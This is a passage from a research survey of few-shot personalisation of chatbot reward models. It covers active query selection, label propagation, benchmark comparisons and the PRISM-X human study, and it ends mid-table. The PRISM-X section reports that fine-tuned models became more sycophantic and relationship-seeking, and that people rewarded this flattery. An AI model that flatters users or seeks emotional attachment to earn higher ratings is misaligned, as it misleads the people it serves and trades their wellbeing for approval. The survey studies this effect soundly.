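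PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues' method for fitting a newcomer's weights, finds the direction in which those weights are most uncertain. A language model then writes a pair of answers, one steered half a step along that direction and the other steered half a step against it. For Lena, this would give a warm answer and a cool one of the same length. After each pick, PReF refits her weights and finds the most uncertain direction again. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to determine a new person's weights.

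### Uncertainty that could change the prediction

A weight can be very uncertain even when it is clear which answer is better. Suppose a model estimates the gap between two answers as 2 ± 1.5, and the gap in another pair as 0.3 ± 0.8. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range, from 0.5 to 3.5, favours the same answer. The second range, from −0.5 to 1.1, includes zero, so either answer could be better.

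Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, build this idea into a simple rule: ask about the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated gap|.

The two pairs above score −0.5 and 0.5, so the rule selects the closer pair. A rule based only on the margin of error would select the other.

They also analyse how best to divide a budget of labels. If λ gives each pair's share of the labels, and s(z) is the resulting standard error for the gap in pair z, their objective is

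min over λ of max over pairs z of s(z) / |true gap of z|.

The true gaps are unknown, so Zhao and Jun's method estimates them in rounds. After each round it drops the pairs whose winner is clear and asks for more labels only on the rest. They prove that it finds the right winner of every pair with a probability chosen in advance. The leading term in the number of labels is close to the minimum for any method with the same guarantee, unless some true gap is very large. Ignoring logarithms and fixed constants, this term is within a factor of 1.2 of a lower bound if the largest gap is 2, and within a factor of 19 if it is 5.

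The benefit is greatest when a few preferences are much weaker than the rest. Suppose a model has to learn ten separate preferences, nine with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. A rule based only on the margin of error divides its labels almost evenly, so the number of labels it needs is proportional to 10/0.1², or 1,000. The simple rule stops collecting labels for the strong preferences early, so the number it needs is proportional to 10 + 1/0.1², or 110.

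These results describe how the number of questions grows, but they don't give the actual number a newcomer would have to answer. The full method begins with a warm-up phase that, by its formula, takes more than two million labels for ten features, 100 pairs and 95% confidence. Zhao and Jun used a much shorter warm-up in their simulation.

They tested the simple rule on Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, where it produced more accurate reward models than random selection and four other methods. Their simulation shows why choosing pairs only for their uncertain outcomes can work badly. Of 100 pairs, 40 were close and differed in nearly the same direction. A method that always selected the pair predicted to be closest to a tie kept selecting from those 40, so it gained little information about the other directions and did much worse than every alternative.

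Zhao and Jun's objective gives a mistake on a near-tie the same weight as any other mistake. This makes sense for a reward model that has to rank every pair correctly. Mistakes on near-ties matter less for Lena, because she loses little when the chatbot gives her the slightly worse of two similar answers.

### Finding one good answer

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, set the narrower goal of finding the best answer to a single question. Their method, UserAlign, starts with a pool of 20 or 40 candidates. It shows the person the candidate with the highest estimated score next to the one that could beat it by the most under any weights not yet ruled out. It stops when no other candidate could beat the top one by more than a set amount.

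To reach that point quickly, UserAlign treats every pick as correct and rules out all weights that contradict it. If Lena follows her taste 80% of the time, the chance that she makes ten picks without a mistake is 11%. One mistake can rule out her true weights, which could lead to unhelpful questions or make the method stop too early. The damage is limited because UserAlign chooses its final answer with an ordinary logistic fit, which allows for mistakes.

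The researchers tested it on 960 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half followed their own tastes, and half played a character described to them. The table shows how often participants preferred the selected answer to the model's default one.

| Task | Random answer | Fit to random pairs | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice, own tastes, 10 comparisons | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
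| Food advice, character, 10 comparisons | 44.2% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Images, own tastes, 20 comparisons | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| Images, character, 20 comparisons | 46.9% | 81.5% | 90.0% |

The methods in the last two columns use the same kind of fit to choose the final answer, so the difference between them measures the benefit of choosing the pairs rather than using random ones. For people following their own tastes, the differences were 9 and 3 points, with a standard error of about 5 points, so chance could account for either result. The gains were clearer for people playing a character, whose preferences may have been simpler. Most of the improvement came from asking for any comparisons, since even random pairs raised the share from 44% to 77% in the food task. Pădurean and colleagues treat every question separately, so a person's comparisons for one question aren't used for the next.

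### Counting the cost of each question

Lena has to read both answers in every comparison, so a question that reveals a lot about her may still give her two answers she dislikes. Regret measures this cost. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, define it for each question as

2 × (utility of the best available answer) − (utility of one shown answer) − (utility of the other),

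and add it up over all questions. Suppose three answers are worth 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 to Lena. Showing her the best and the worst gives a regret of 0.7. Even a chatbot that knew her tastes perfectly would have a regret of 0.2, because it must show two different answers. Subtracting this unavoidable part leaves an excess regret of 0.5. Pairs chosen at random have an average excess of 0.4, so a method that averages 0.2 removes half of the excess regret of random pairs.

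CODuel chooses between six teaching styles for a chatbot tutor. Students arrive one at a time, and each asks 24 questions. CODuel fits a mixture of normal distributions to earlier students' weights and uses it as the prior for the next student. It updates its estimate of that student's weights after every pick, and can show a pair with higher regret now if the student's choice is likely to reduce regret later.

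On three test sets, each with 350 visits by simulated students, CODuel reduced excess regret by 44% to 48% compared with choosing pairs at random. A version that learned about each student from scratch reduced it by 27% to 30%, and the best competing method on each set reduced it by 33% to 38%.

The ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, suggest that this advantage depends little on how CODuel chooses its comparisons. Without the prior from earlier students, excess regret rose by 29% to 31%. Showing the two styles with the lowest expected regret, instead of planning ahead, made no significant difference on the students used for development. The two most promising styles may often be close enough that the choice between them is informative anyway.

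The prior also has to allow for how much students differ. On the test sets, a prior that put everyone close to one typical student raised excess regret by 9% to 30%. To protect against a misleading prior, CODuel uses its prior only when it has predicted earlier students' picks better than starting from scratch would have. In a simulation where users' tastes had nothing in common, removing this check raised excess regret to 13% above that of learning about each user separately.

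A language model simulated all the students, and its choices determined both the feedback CODuel received and the utilities used to measure regret. Two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons as they thought the described students would. The model agreed with one researcher 74.0% of the time and with the other 73.0%, while the researchers agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. This suggests that the model plays its roles about as well as a person would, but real students may have less in common than simulated ones, which would make the prior less useful.

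### Pairs that no longer represent ordinary use

Choosing which pairs to ask about reduces the amount of data needed, but it also changes how often each kind of pair appears. If the reward model can't represent someone's preferences exactly, the fit depends on those frequencies, as Pukdee and colleagues proved for Bradley–Terry training.

Suppose Lena picks the short answer 90% of the time for simple questions and 40% of the time for complicated ones, but the model has a single weight for brevity. If 80% of her questions are simple, a model trained on a representative sample predicts that she picks the short answer 80% of the time. A selection rule might favour complicated questions because their answers differ in more ways. If 80% of the chosen pairs are complicated, the prediction falls to 50%, so the model no longer favours short answers, even for the simple questions she usually asks.

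Accuracy on the chosen pairs wouldn't show this, and would also tend to look low because the rule selects pairs that are hard to predict. Developers therefore need to set aside some randomly chosen comparisons for testing, which leaves few to learn from when a person is willing to make only four.

Choosing pairs based on earlier picks also complicates the statistics, because Zhao and Jun's formula for the margin of error requires that earlier picks not influence which pairs the method asks about. Their full method therefore asks all the questions from its main rounds again at the end and fits the final model only to the new labels, which roughly doubles the labelling in those rounds.

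### Labelling answers nobody has judged

Developers can use a language model to generate as many answers as they like, but only Lena can say which ones she prefers. PerSPL, a method from Xu and colleagues, has four steps and uses the comparisons she has made to guess her opinion of answers she hasn't seen.

1. Train a personal reward model on real comparisons, with a small penalty on ((winner's score + loser's score)/2)². This centres each pair near zero.
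2. For each person, fit a curve that gives the chance that an answer with a particular score was one they picked. The curve can never fall as the score rises.
3. Score a shared pool of unjudged answers. Label an answer as liked or disliked if the curve is confident enough, and ignore the rest.
4. Retrain the model from random starting values on the real comparisons and the new labels together, then repeat from step 2.

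Without the centring, the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores would make a single threshold meaningless.

Suppose the answers in Lena's four pairs have these scores.

| Pair | Answer she picked | Answer she rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The best curve is 0% up to −0.3, 50% between −0.1 and 0.2, and 100% from 0.4 up. Her threshold δ is the lowest score at which the curve reaches 50%, which is −0.1. If PerSPL requires 80% confidence, it labels an unjudged answer scoring 0.5 as liked, labels one scoring −0.6 as disliked, and ignores one scoring 0.1. The loss for a liked answer with score r is −log σ(r − δ), and for a disliked one it is −log σ(δ − r). PerSPL can label the same answer as liked for Ruth and disliked for Omar.

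This example also shows a weakness of small support sets. The curve reaches 0% and 100% from three answers at each end, far too few to justify certainty. In the main tests, each new labeller supplied between 9 and 50 comparisons.

The added labels contain no new evidence about Lena, because they come from the model's own estimate of her taste. Suppose the model estimates from four picks a 74% chance that she prefers a shorter answer. If it counted 40 of its own labels as further picks of short answers, the same calculation would give 94%. If she had picked the four answers for their plain language, the extra labels would only make the model more confident in a wrong estimate.

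### How much the added labels help

Xu and colleagues tested each combination of centring and unjudged answers. The table shows how many points of pairwise accuracy the unjudged answers added or removed.

| Data | Seen, no centring | Seen, with centring | Unseen, no centring | Unseen, with centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, less varied tastes | −4.4 | +0.7 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| HelpSteer2, more varied tastes | −2.9 | +0.5 | −1.3 | +0.4 |
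| Reddit, 100 comparisons per seen labeller | −5.8 | +1.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Reddit, 150 comparisons per seen labeller | −6.5 | +1.8 | −7.1 | 0.0 |

Without centring, the unjudged answers made the model worse in every case, as expected if it were learning from its own mistakes. With centring, they helped modestly for labellers seen in training. For new labellers the gain was at most 0.6 points, so PerSPL did little to solve Lena's problem in these tests. The HelpSteer2 labellers were also simulated, by giving different weights to real people's ratings.

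Unlabelled answers help more when they resemble the labelled ones. In a test with simulated labellers and 20% of the labels reversed, unlabelled answers added 3.21 points when they came from the same language models as the labelled ones, and 0.66 points when they all came from other models.

Xu and colleagues also compared PerSPL with Meta Reward Modeling, which learns where to start each labeller's weights, while reversing a growing share of the labels. PerSPL's lead grew to 5.07 points when they reversed 40% of the labels and 6.69 points when they reversed half. The second figure is hard to interpret because labels reversed half the time contain no information about anyone's taste.

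### Spreading labels with a probe

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, use a few hundred labels to infer labels for a much larger set of pairs. As a language model processes an answer, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers train a linear probe on activations from the layers just past the middle of the network to predict whether people picked or rejected the answer. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and passes it through the logistic function.

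The method trains the probe on up to 500 labelled pairs, then uses it to label up to 50,000 others by marking the answer with the higher prediction as the winner. It then applies ordinary preference training, such as DPO. Because the method pools labels across people and needs far more than Lena would supply, it suits a group, such as the nurses at a hospital, better than one person.

The probe's labels are often wrong. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, they matched people's choices 57% to 62% of the time, though people agree with each other only about 63% of the time on that dataset. Training on the probe's labels still usually helped. The researchers trained one version of each model directly on 500 labels and another on 50,000 labels that the probe produced from those 500. An AI judge preferred the second version for four of the five models, by 0.4 to 18.4 points. The smallest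 model did slightly worse with the probe's labels.

The 50,000 labels added by the probe are only as useful as a much smaller number of labels from people. With DPO, training directly on people's labels overtook the probe once there were somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 of them. A probe tends to make the same mistake on every similar pair, so labelling more of them doesn't correct it, whereas independent errors would largely cancel out over 50,000 pairs.

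Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO, the loss that aims for a fixed gap, tolerates these errors best, but some of their results give a reason to doubt this. On two other datasets, all five models did better after IPO training on random labels than after training on the probe's. IPO's good results elsewhere may therefore not be due to the quality of the labels. Their evidence for DPO is more consistent, since the probe's labels beat random ones in nine of the ten corresponding tests.

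Using a model's activations may also bring in preferences the model learned in earlier training. Galatolo and Beloucif grouped PRISM conversations by participants' location and age, then compared the average activations for chosen and rejected answers. The averages were clearly different in a model trained only to predict text, but much closer, or indistinguishable, after the model was also trained on instructions and preferences. The researchers take this as a sign that models with this further training are poor judges for people whose preferences differ from those in the training data. The result suggests this but doesn't establish it, because a probe may still be able to tell the answers apart when their averages have moved closer together.

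Using a small model as a judge worked less well than using the probe. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, five models judging the same pairs scored between 47% and 51%, no better than guessing. Most of the evaluation still relies on a larger AI judge, which could have the same kind of bias. Four people checked 250 pairs of answers and found the same overall pattern, but the test of trained models on PRISM measured only how closely the models' answers resembled the ones participants had chosen.

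## How well adaptation works in tests

Most results so far come from the people who designed each method, and they chose their own data, base models and number of comparisons. A fair test requires running the methods on the same labellers and asking people whether they like the adapted answers. Asking people is necessary because a model can predict choices more accurately without helping a chatbot write better answers.

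### Eight methods on the same data

Dong and colleagues tested eight ways of predicting labellers' choices, six of which use information about the labeller. One of their three datasets contains choices by the five most active labellers from the Reddit summaries. The other two use simulated labellers. In PersonalLLM, eight existing reward models act as labellers, and each always picks the answer it scores higher. In P-SOUPS, six invented personas have opposing preferences about expertise, amount of information and style. The table gives pairwise accuracy for seen labellers, using the largest training sets.

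| Method | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Pooled training | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| Labeller's ID in the prompt | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| Similar past choices in the prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| VPL | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| GPO | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| A separate model for each labeller | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| A learned embedding for each labeller | 88% | 68% | 86% |

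The reward-model version of P-DPO, in the last row, performed best. The choice of method mattered a great deal on P-SOUPS and much less on the Reddit summaries, where all but one method scored between 59% and 68%. Putting past choices in the prompt did no better than guessing on any dataset. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the limits of a seven-billion-parameter model, so a larger one might do better.

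The learned embeddings needed a lot of data. With only 1,000 training comparisons on P-SOUPS, they reached 55%, while separate models reached 74%. So when there is little data to tell people with opposite preferences apart, sharing a model between them can be worse than using separate models.

Average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy for an individual labeller. One of the eight PersonalLLM labellers agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs. Pooled training predicted 35% of this labeller's choices, which is worse than chance. A separate model predicted 71% and GPO 81%, but the learned embeddings, which had the best average, predicted only 57%. Averaging over groups instead of people partly addresses this problem, because small groups then count as much as large ones. Zhang and colleagues averaged this way and found that P-GenRM, which writes criteria for each person, had the highest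 accuracy of the methods they compared, at 65.21%.

### The room for personalisation

Dong and colleagues explain the differences between datasets by the room for personalisation, which is the gap between two limits:

room = labellers' own consistency − accuracy of a pooled model.

The simulated labellers never contradict themselves, so the highest possible score is 100%. On P-SOUPS, pooled training scored 49%, and the learned embeddings gained 37 of the remaining 51 points. On PersonalLLM, they gained 14 of a possible 26 points. On the Reddit summaries, they gained only 4 points. Nobody knows how consistent those five labellers were, although Dong and colleagues think human consistency is unlikely to exceed 90%.

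A labeller's consistency is a useful upper limit on a model's accuracy if it means how often she picks her usual favourite, rather than how often she repeats a choice. Suppose Lena picks her usual favourite 80% of the time on every pair. Shown the same pair twice, she will make the same choice 68% of the time, but a model that knows her favourites will predict 80% of her choices. Using the repeat rate as the limit would therefore make the room for improvement look 12 points smaller than it is.

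The room for improvement also includes errors unrelated to personal taste. Pooled training scored 64% on the Reddit summaries, but each of the five labellers agreed with the majority on 81% to 87% of pairs. A pooled model that always predicted the majority's choice would therefore beat every method in the table. (This slightly overstates the advantage, because each labeller's own vote counts towards the majority.) On this dataset, developers would gain more from predicting the group's preferences better than from modelling the differences between labellers.

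### Thirty comparisons from a new labeller

To test adaptation to new labellers, Dong and colleagues used only PersonalLLM, where mixing the existing reward models produces new simulated people.

| Method | 30 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model, not adapted | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Model of the most similar seen labeller | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Pooled model, trained further on the new comparisons | 71% | 73% | 72% |
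| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

A separate model trained on a new labeller's full data scored 85%, so GPO came within two points of it with 30 comparisons. The two simpler methods gained almost nothing, and further training on so few examples made the pooled model slightly worse.

This is a strong result for methods that learn how to adapt, but the conditions were favourable. The new labellers made no mistakes, and their tastes were mixtures of tastes already in the training data. GPO did much worse on the other datasets, even for labellers seen in training. On P-SOUPS it was only two points better than pooled training, and on the Reddit summaries it was five points worse. Thirty comparisons are also more than seven times as many as Lena has made.

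### Losses on safety and reasoning tests

Fitting a reward model to someone's preferences can make it worse at judgements that should be the same for everyone. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that was good at recognising safe answers and correct reasoning, trained it further on each dataset, and measured its accuracy on RewardBench before and after.

| Training data | Method | Safety | Reasoning |
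|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original reward model | 92% | 84% |
| Reddit summaries | Pooled | 87% | 83% |
| Reddit summaries | Separate models | 93% | 84% |
| PersonalLLM | Pooled | 83% | 75% |
| PersonalLLM | Separate models | 88% | 83% |
| P-SOUPS | Pooled | 70% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS | Separate models | 82% | 77% |

They report declines of up to 20%, which they call a "personalization tax". The name is misleading, because pooled training caused larger declines than separate models did on every dataset. On P-SOUPS, safety accuracy fell by 22 points with pooled training and by 10 with separate models. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from further training on these data, whether or not the model adapts to anyone. The contradictory labels in P-SOUPS may add to the damage, since a pooled model has to fit both sides of every disagreement and can end up fitting neither.

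The losses still matter to a developer because a chatbot that uses one of these reward models to choose between answers would pick unsafe ones more often than before. Measuring pairwise accuracy on the labellers' own comparisons would not reveal this increase.

### A comparison from October 2026

Xu and colleagues ran a more recent comparison to test PerSPL, their method for using unjudged answers. It covers four datasets, two of which contain real people's choices. The figures below are for unseen labellers, and "support set" means the number of comparisons each labeller supplied.

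| Method | PersonalLLM (simulated) | HelpSteer2 (simulated) | Reddit summaries | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support set | 9 | 10 | 50 | 12 |
| Existing reward model, no further training | 82.4% | 67.4% | 64.6% | 76.9% |
| Pooled training | 89.0% | 63.2% | 64.3% | 78.1% |
| VPL | 89.8% | 59.6% | 56.9% | 61.9% |
| GPO | 89.6% | 66.4% | 64.6% | 77.7% |
| PAL | 85.2% | 56.9% | 56.4% | 58.4% |
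| LoRe | 94.0% | 70.1% | 68.4% | 78.4% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 92.0% | 70.9% | 69.8% | 77.2% |
| PerSPL | 95.5% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 81.0% |

PerSPL came first on every dataset, but its designers ran the tests, and the methods didn't all use the same base model. VPL used GPT-2 and PAL used OPT-350M, both small language models, because their published code uses them. The other methods used an eight-billion-parameter reward model. The low scores for VPL and PAL may therefore be due more to the base models than to the methods.

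The pooled model is also a weak baseline on some datasets. On HelpSteer2, pooled training made the existing reward model four points worse, so a method could beat it without adapting to any labeller. On the Reddit summaries, the results of pooled training varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 3.8 points) that their average is an unreliable baseline.

In the earlier tests of LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling on the Reddit summaries, the adapted models scored between 66% and 70%, and the pooled models between 60% and 68%. How much adaptation appears to help therefore depends heavily on how good the pooled model is.

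Chatbot Arena is the closest of the four to ordinary chatbot use, since its users wrote their own prompts and judged the answers. But only 38 people had made enough comparisons to be included, and Xu and colleagues held back 571 comparisons for testing, or about 15 per person. Half of the people were unseen in each run, so PerSPL's lead of 2.9 points over pooled training amounts to roughly eight more correct predictions. Xu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 1.1 to 4.3 points for its lead over LoRe, the best rival overall. This interval reflects variation between five runs that reshuffled the same 38 people, so it doesn't show how the methods would compare on new people.

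Collecting more comparisons from each new labeller helped only slightly. On a version of HelpSteer2 with more varied tastes, increasing the support set from 10 comparisons to 50 raised PerSPL's accuracy from 65.5% to 66.0%. Ten comparisons may be enough to estimate a few weights, or the model may have too few weights to benefit from the other forty.

### Why accuracy may not lead to better answers

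Pairwise accuracy counts mistakes but doesn't measure their consequences. Suppose two reward models are both right on about 90% of pairs. Model 1 makes mistakes only when the two answers are nearly equally good. Model 2 ranks ordinary answers perfectly but gives its highest scores to the worst 5% of answers, such as very short ones that leave out the dose. It is wrong whenever one of these bad answers is paired with an ordinary one, which is the case for 9.5% of random pairs.

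Suppose a chatbot writes 40 answers and shows Lena the one with the highest score. With Model 1, she gets one of the best. With Model 2, she gets a bad answer if any of the 40 are bad, which has a 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, chance of happening. The accuracy test gives no reason to prefer either model.

*R-Align* (2026) reports a real case of this kind, although it doesn't involve personalisation. Two reward models performed similarly on three standard benchmarks. When the researchers used each to train the same eight-billion-parameter policy, the scores rose steadily both times, but one of the resulting policies became much worse at general tasks, science, coding and following instructions.

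Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to build a test of personal preferences that predicts the quality of answers. They began with 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote a preferred answer that covered those points and another that avoided them. Human annotators scored both kinds of answer from 1 to 5. The preferred answers averaged about 4.9 for coverage of the user's points, and the others about 1.5. For factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, the preferred answers averaged between 4.9 and 5.0 and the others between 4.3 and 4.7.

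The best reward model on this test was Gemini 3 Flash, which was 72% to 76% accurate on three groups of topics. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models struggle with personal preferences. But in the main test the models received no information about the user, so they could not adapt to them. They may have done better than chance because the preferred answers were also slightly better in general, or because many users want the same things. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the answers, which may have given it an advantage.

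Accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues added the user's past questions to the prompt. It recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a second model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted. A user's history can therefore help, but an ordinary reward model may be unable to use it directly.

The researchers ranked six reward models by accuracy on the test and then by the quality of the answers they produced, to see whether the test predicts better answers. In one version, each reward model chose the best of 16 answers, and in another, it was used to train a small policy. An AI judge scored the results using the user's list of points. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and averages 0 if they are unrelated.

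| Accuracy test | Best of 16 answers | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, filtered for personal differences | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM, filtered for personal differences | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Six models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. A random ordering of six models would reach a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues note that each model's accuracy is based on hundreds of pairs, but that makes the six accuracies precise without increasing the number of models. Their benchmark also has a built-in advantage over the other two, because the AI judge used the same lists of points that defined the benchmark's preferred answers.

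Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. They ranked reward models by accuracy and by how well they guide a policy, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs of models that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, and it ranged from 0.08 to 0.31. Someone who chose between two reward models by accuracy would therefore pick the better guide only 54% to 66% of the time.

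On Pref-LaMP, a benchmark that Rezk and colleagues introduced, reward models whose accuracies differed by 20 points led to almost identical answers. With a seven-billion-parameter model, putting a person's examples in the prompt beat the best reward-based method by about 3 points on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference text. Dong and colleagues found the reverse when they used past choices in a prompt to predict comparisons. A model may be able to imitate a person's examples in its writing even if it can't judge which of two answers they would prefer. Word overlap is a crude measure of whether a person would like an answer, so it's better to ask people.

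### Asking the people themselves

Kirk and colleagues ran PRISM-X, the largest human test of adaptation described here. They invited participants from the original PRISM study back after about two years, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each compared four models without knowing which was which.

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, as released by Meta.
- The pooled model was the same Llama after DPO training on everyone's PRISM comparisons.
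- The personal model was the same Llama after P-DPO training, with an embedding learned from the participant's own comparisons.
- The prompted model was a Llama with eight or 70 billion parameters and no further training. Its prompt contained either the participant's demographics or those demographics and a summary of their preferences written by GPT-4o.

Participants held four conversations: one on any subject, one about their values, one on a controversial topic and one about their emotional wellbeing. The original study had not included the wellbeing conversation. In each conversation, participants wrote an opening message, saw four models' answers side by side and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated how much they would pay for each.

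| Model | Favourite first answer | Rating compared with the generic model | Weekly price compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

Kirk and colleagues analysed the first choices with an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to four options, so their estimates also give the chance that one model would beat another in a direct comparison. The generic model would lose to the pooled model 57% of the time and to the personal model 59% of the time. The personal model would beat the pooled one only 53% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on a varied group of people, and learning about each individual added little.

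Adaptation may not have added anything. If the personal and pooled models were equally good, a difference in first choices this large would appear 4.5% of the time, or 5.4% after a correction for the number of tests. After the full conversations, participants didn't rank either model first significantly more often than the other, but they did rate the personal model significantly higher, by an average of 1.5 points out of 100. An average this small could hide a large benefit for a few people. It would be the same if the personal model were 15 points better for a tenth of participants and no better for the rest.

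The small difference between the personal and pooled models is harder to interpret for two reasons. People who ask about similar things may like similar answers, so the pooled model can adapt to the prompt without information about who wrote it. Kirk and colleagues suggest this happened if participants returned to topics they had raised two years earlier. The two models also had different training losses, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the embedding. Giving some participants another person's embedding would have tested this effect more directly.

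The tests in which prompting did poorly used fairly small models and simple prompts. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with the most capable models. Their results don't show that the memory features in commercial chatbots are useless.

All 530 participants were seen labellers, because both fine-tuned models had learned from their comparisons. The experiment therefore did not directly test adaptation from a support set. It gives some reason for modest expectations, since four comparisons will usually provide less information about a person than the full PRISM history each participant had supplied. It also does not show whether the pooled model would please people whose comparisons were not in the pool, although the model's advantage did extend to conversations about emotional wellbeing, a subject on which it had no PRISM data.

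### Longer and more flattering answers

Part of the fine-tuned models' advantage came from length. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 1.57, so the 49-character difference from the generic model would multiply them by 1.57^0.49, or 1.25. The actual increase in odds over the generic model was a factor of 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the personal one. On this rough calculation, length could explain about four-fifths of the pooled model's advantage (measured in log odds) and three-fifths of the personal model's.

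By the same calculation, the prompted model's shorter answers should multiply its odds by 0.82, and the observed figure was 0.80. Its failure may therefore have had little to do with the personal information in its prompt. When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant, while the personal model kept a significant advantage over the generic one. Longer answers may also contain more useful information, so controlling for length can remove some real benefit along with the bias.

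Fine-tuning also changed what the models said. An AI grader scored the answers from 1 to 10 on four traits, and a statistical model estimated how each trait affected people's ratings with length and the other traits held constant.

| Trait | Change after fine-tuning | Effect of one point on a person's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | +4.9 |
| Sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) | +0.50 | +2.3 |
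| Relationship-seeking (acting like a friend) | +0.63 | +1.1 |
| Taking clear positions | −0.11 | no significant effect |

Multiplying the two columns suggests that more specific content contributed roughly 2.2 rating points, sycophancy 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. People therefore rewarded the models mostly for being more useful, but also for flattering them. These are associations between traits and ratings, so something else about the flattering answers may have appealed to people.

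Sycophancy also built up during conversations. When a model was more sycophantic in one turn, the person tended to be slightly more sycophantic in the next, and the person's sycophancy had a stronger effect on the model's. Kirk and colleagues cite research linking sycophantic AI to less considerate behaviour towards others, and relationship-seeking AI to emotional attachment. Their experiment lasted less than an hour on average, so it couldn't measure these effects.

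These changes aren't unique to personalisation, because the estimates combine the personal and pooled models. Training on short-term preferences seems enough to produce them. A personal model could in principle do better for someone who dislikes flattery, but it could also flatter others more.

### Simulated labellers against real ones

The evidence for many of the methods described earlier comes from simulated labellers, so Kirk and colleagues checked how well they stand in for real people. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, values and wishes about AI behaviour, and had it play that person. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In another, it held its own conversations and then ranked the models.

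| Who ranked the models | Match with the participant's favourite | Agreement with the participant's ranking (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| The same participant's ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

The simulations were much better at predicting the models' overall popularity. The correlation between simulated and human estimates was 0.98 or higher in both versions, although the version given the real conversations ranked the pooled model slightly above the personal one.

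A simulator could ignore the profile and pick favourites at random, in the proportions that people chose the first answers. Its overall result would be perfect, but it would match a given person's choice only 26% of the time. Judging by the estimated odds, always picking the personal model would match about a third of participants' final favourites, which is no worse than GPT-4o did when it held its own conversations.

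GPT-4o also strongly favoured whichever model came first. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%. People ranked the first best 24.1% of the time and the last 28.6%. GPT-4o's messages were more polished, more flattering and less varied than people's, and avoided subjects such as abortion. The models in turn gave it more sycophantic and opinionated answers than they gave people.

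Newer simulators may be more realistic, but these results weaken the evidence from simulated labellers most for the individual preferences that adaptation depends on. A simulator may correctly identify which of two methods is better on average, but it can't show whether a method has learned what Lena in particular likes unless it already reproduces her preferences.

### Which behaviour should stay fixed

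Even if a method predicted Lena's choices perfectly, developers would still have to decide which of her preferences a chatbot should follow. Fairness is part of the case for following more of them. Dong and colleagues point out that a fairly small group of researchers and companies decides what language models should aim for, and they argue that personalisation could make this more democratic. In their test, the labeller who usually disagreed with the majority was much better off with a separate model. Keeping a chatbot's behaviour fixed also means choosing whose preferences it follows. If most labellers think comfort after a death should be secular, fixing that choice for everyone would fail a person who wants to pray.

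The case for limiting adaptation starts with the information missing from a person's choices. Cai and colleagues warn that a reward model trained only on someone's past judgements may exaggerate their more extreme preferences. They also expect personal reward models to be easier for a policy to exploit, because each learns from a small and possibly narrow set of feedback. Dong and colleagues add that adaptation risks reinforcing people's biases and increasing political polarisation, which affect people other than the user. A user may sincerely and consistently prefer answers that insult a neighbour's religion, but their comparisons don't record the harm of satisfying that preference.

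Both sides can accept that Ruth's taste should decide how long the painkiller answer is, but not what dose is safe. This takes some care to implement. Suppose developers add a shared safety score to each person's own score.

| Answer | Ruth's own score | Safety score | Total | Total if Ruth's scores triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line, no maximum dose | 3 | −1 | 2 | 8 |
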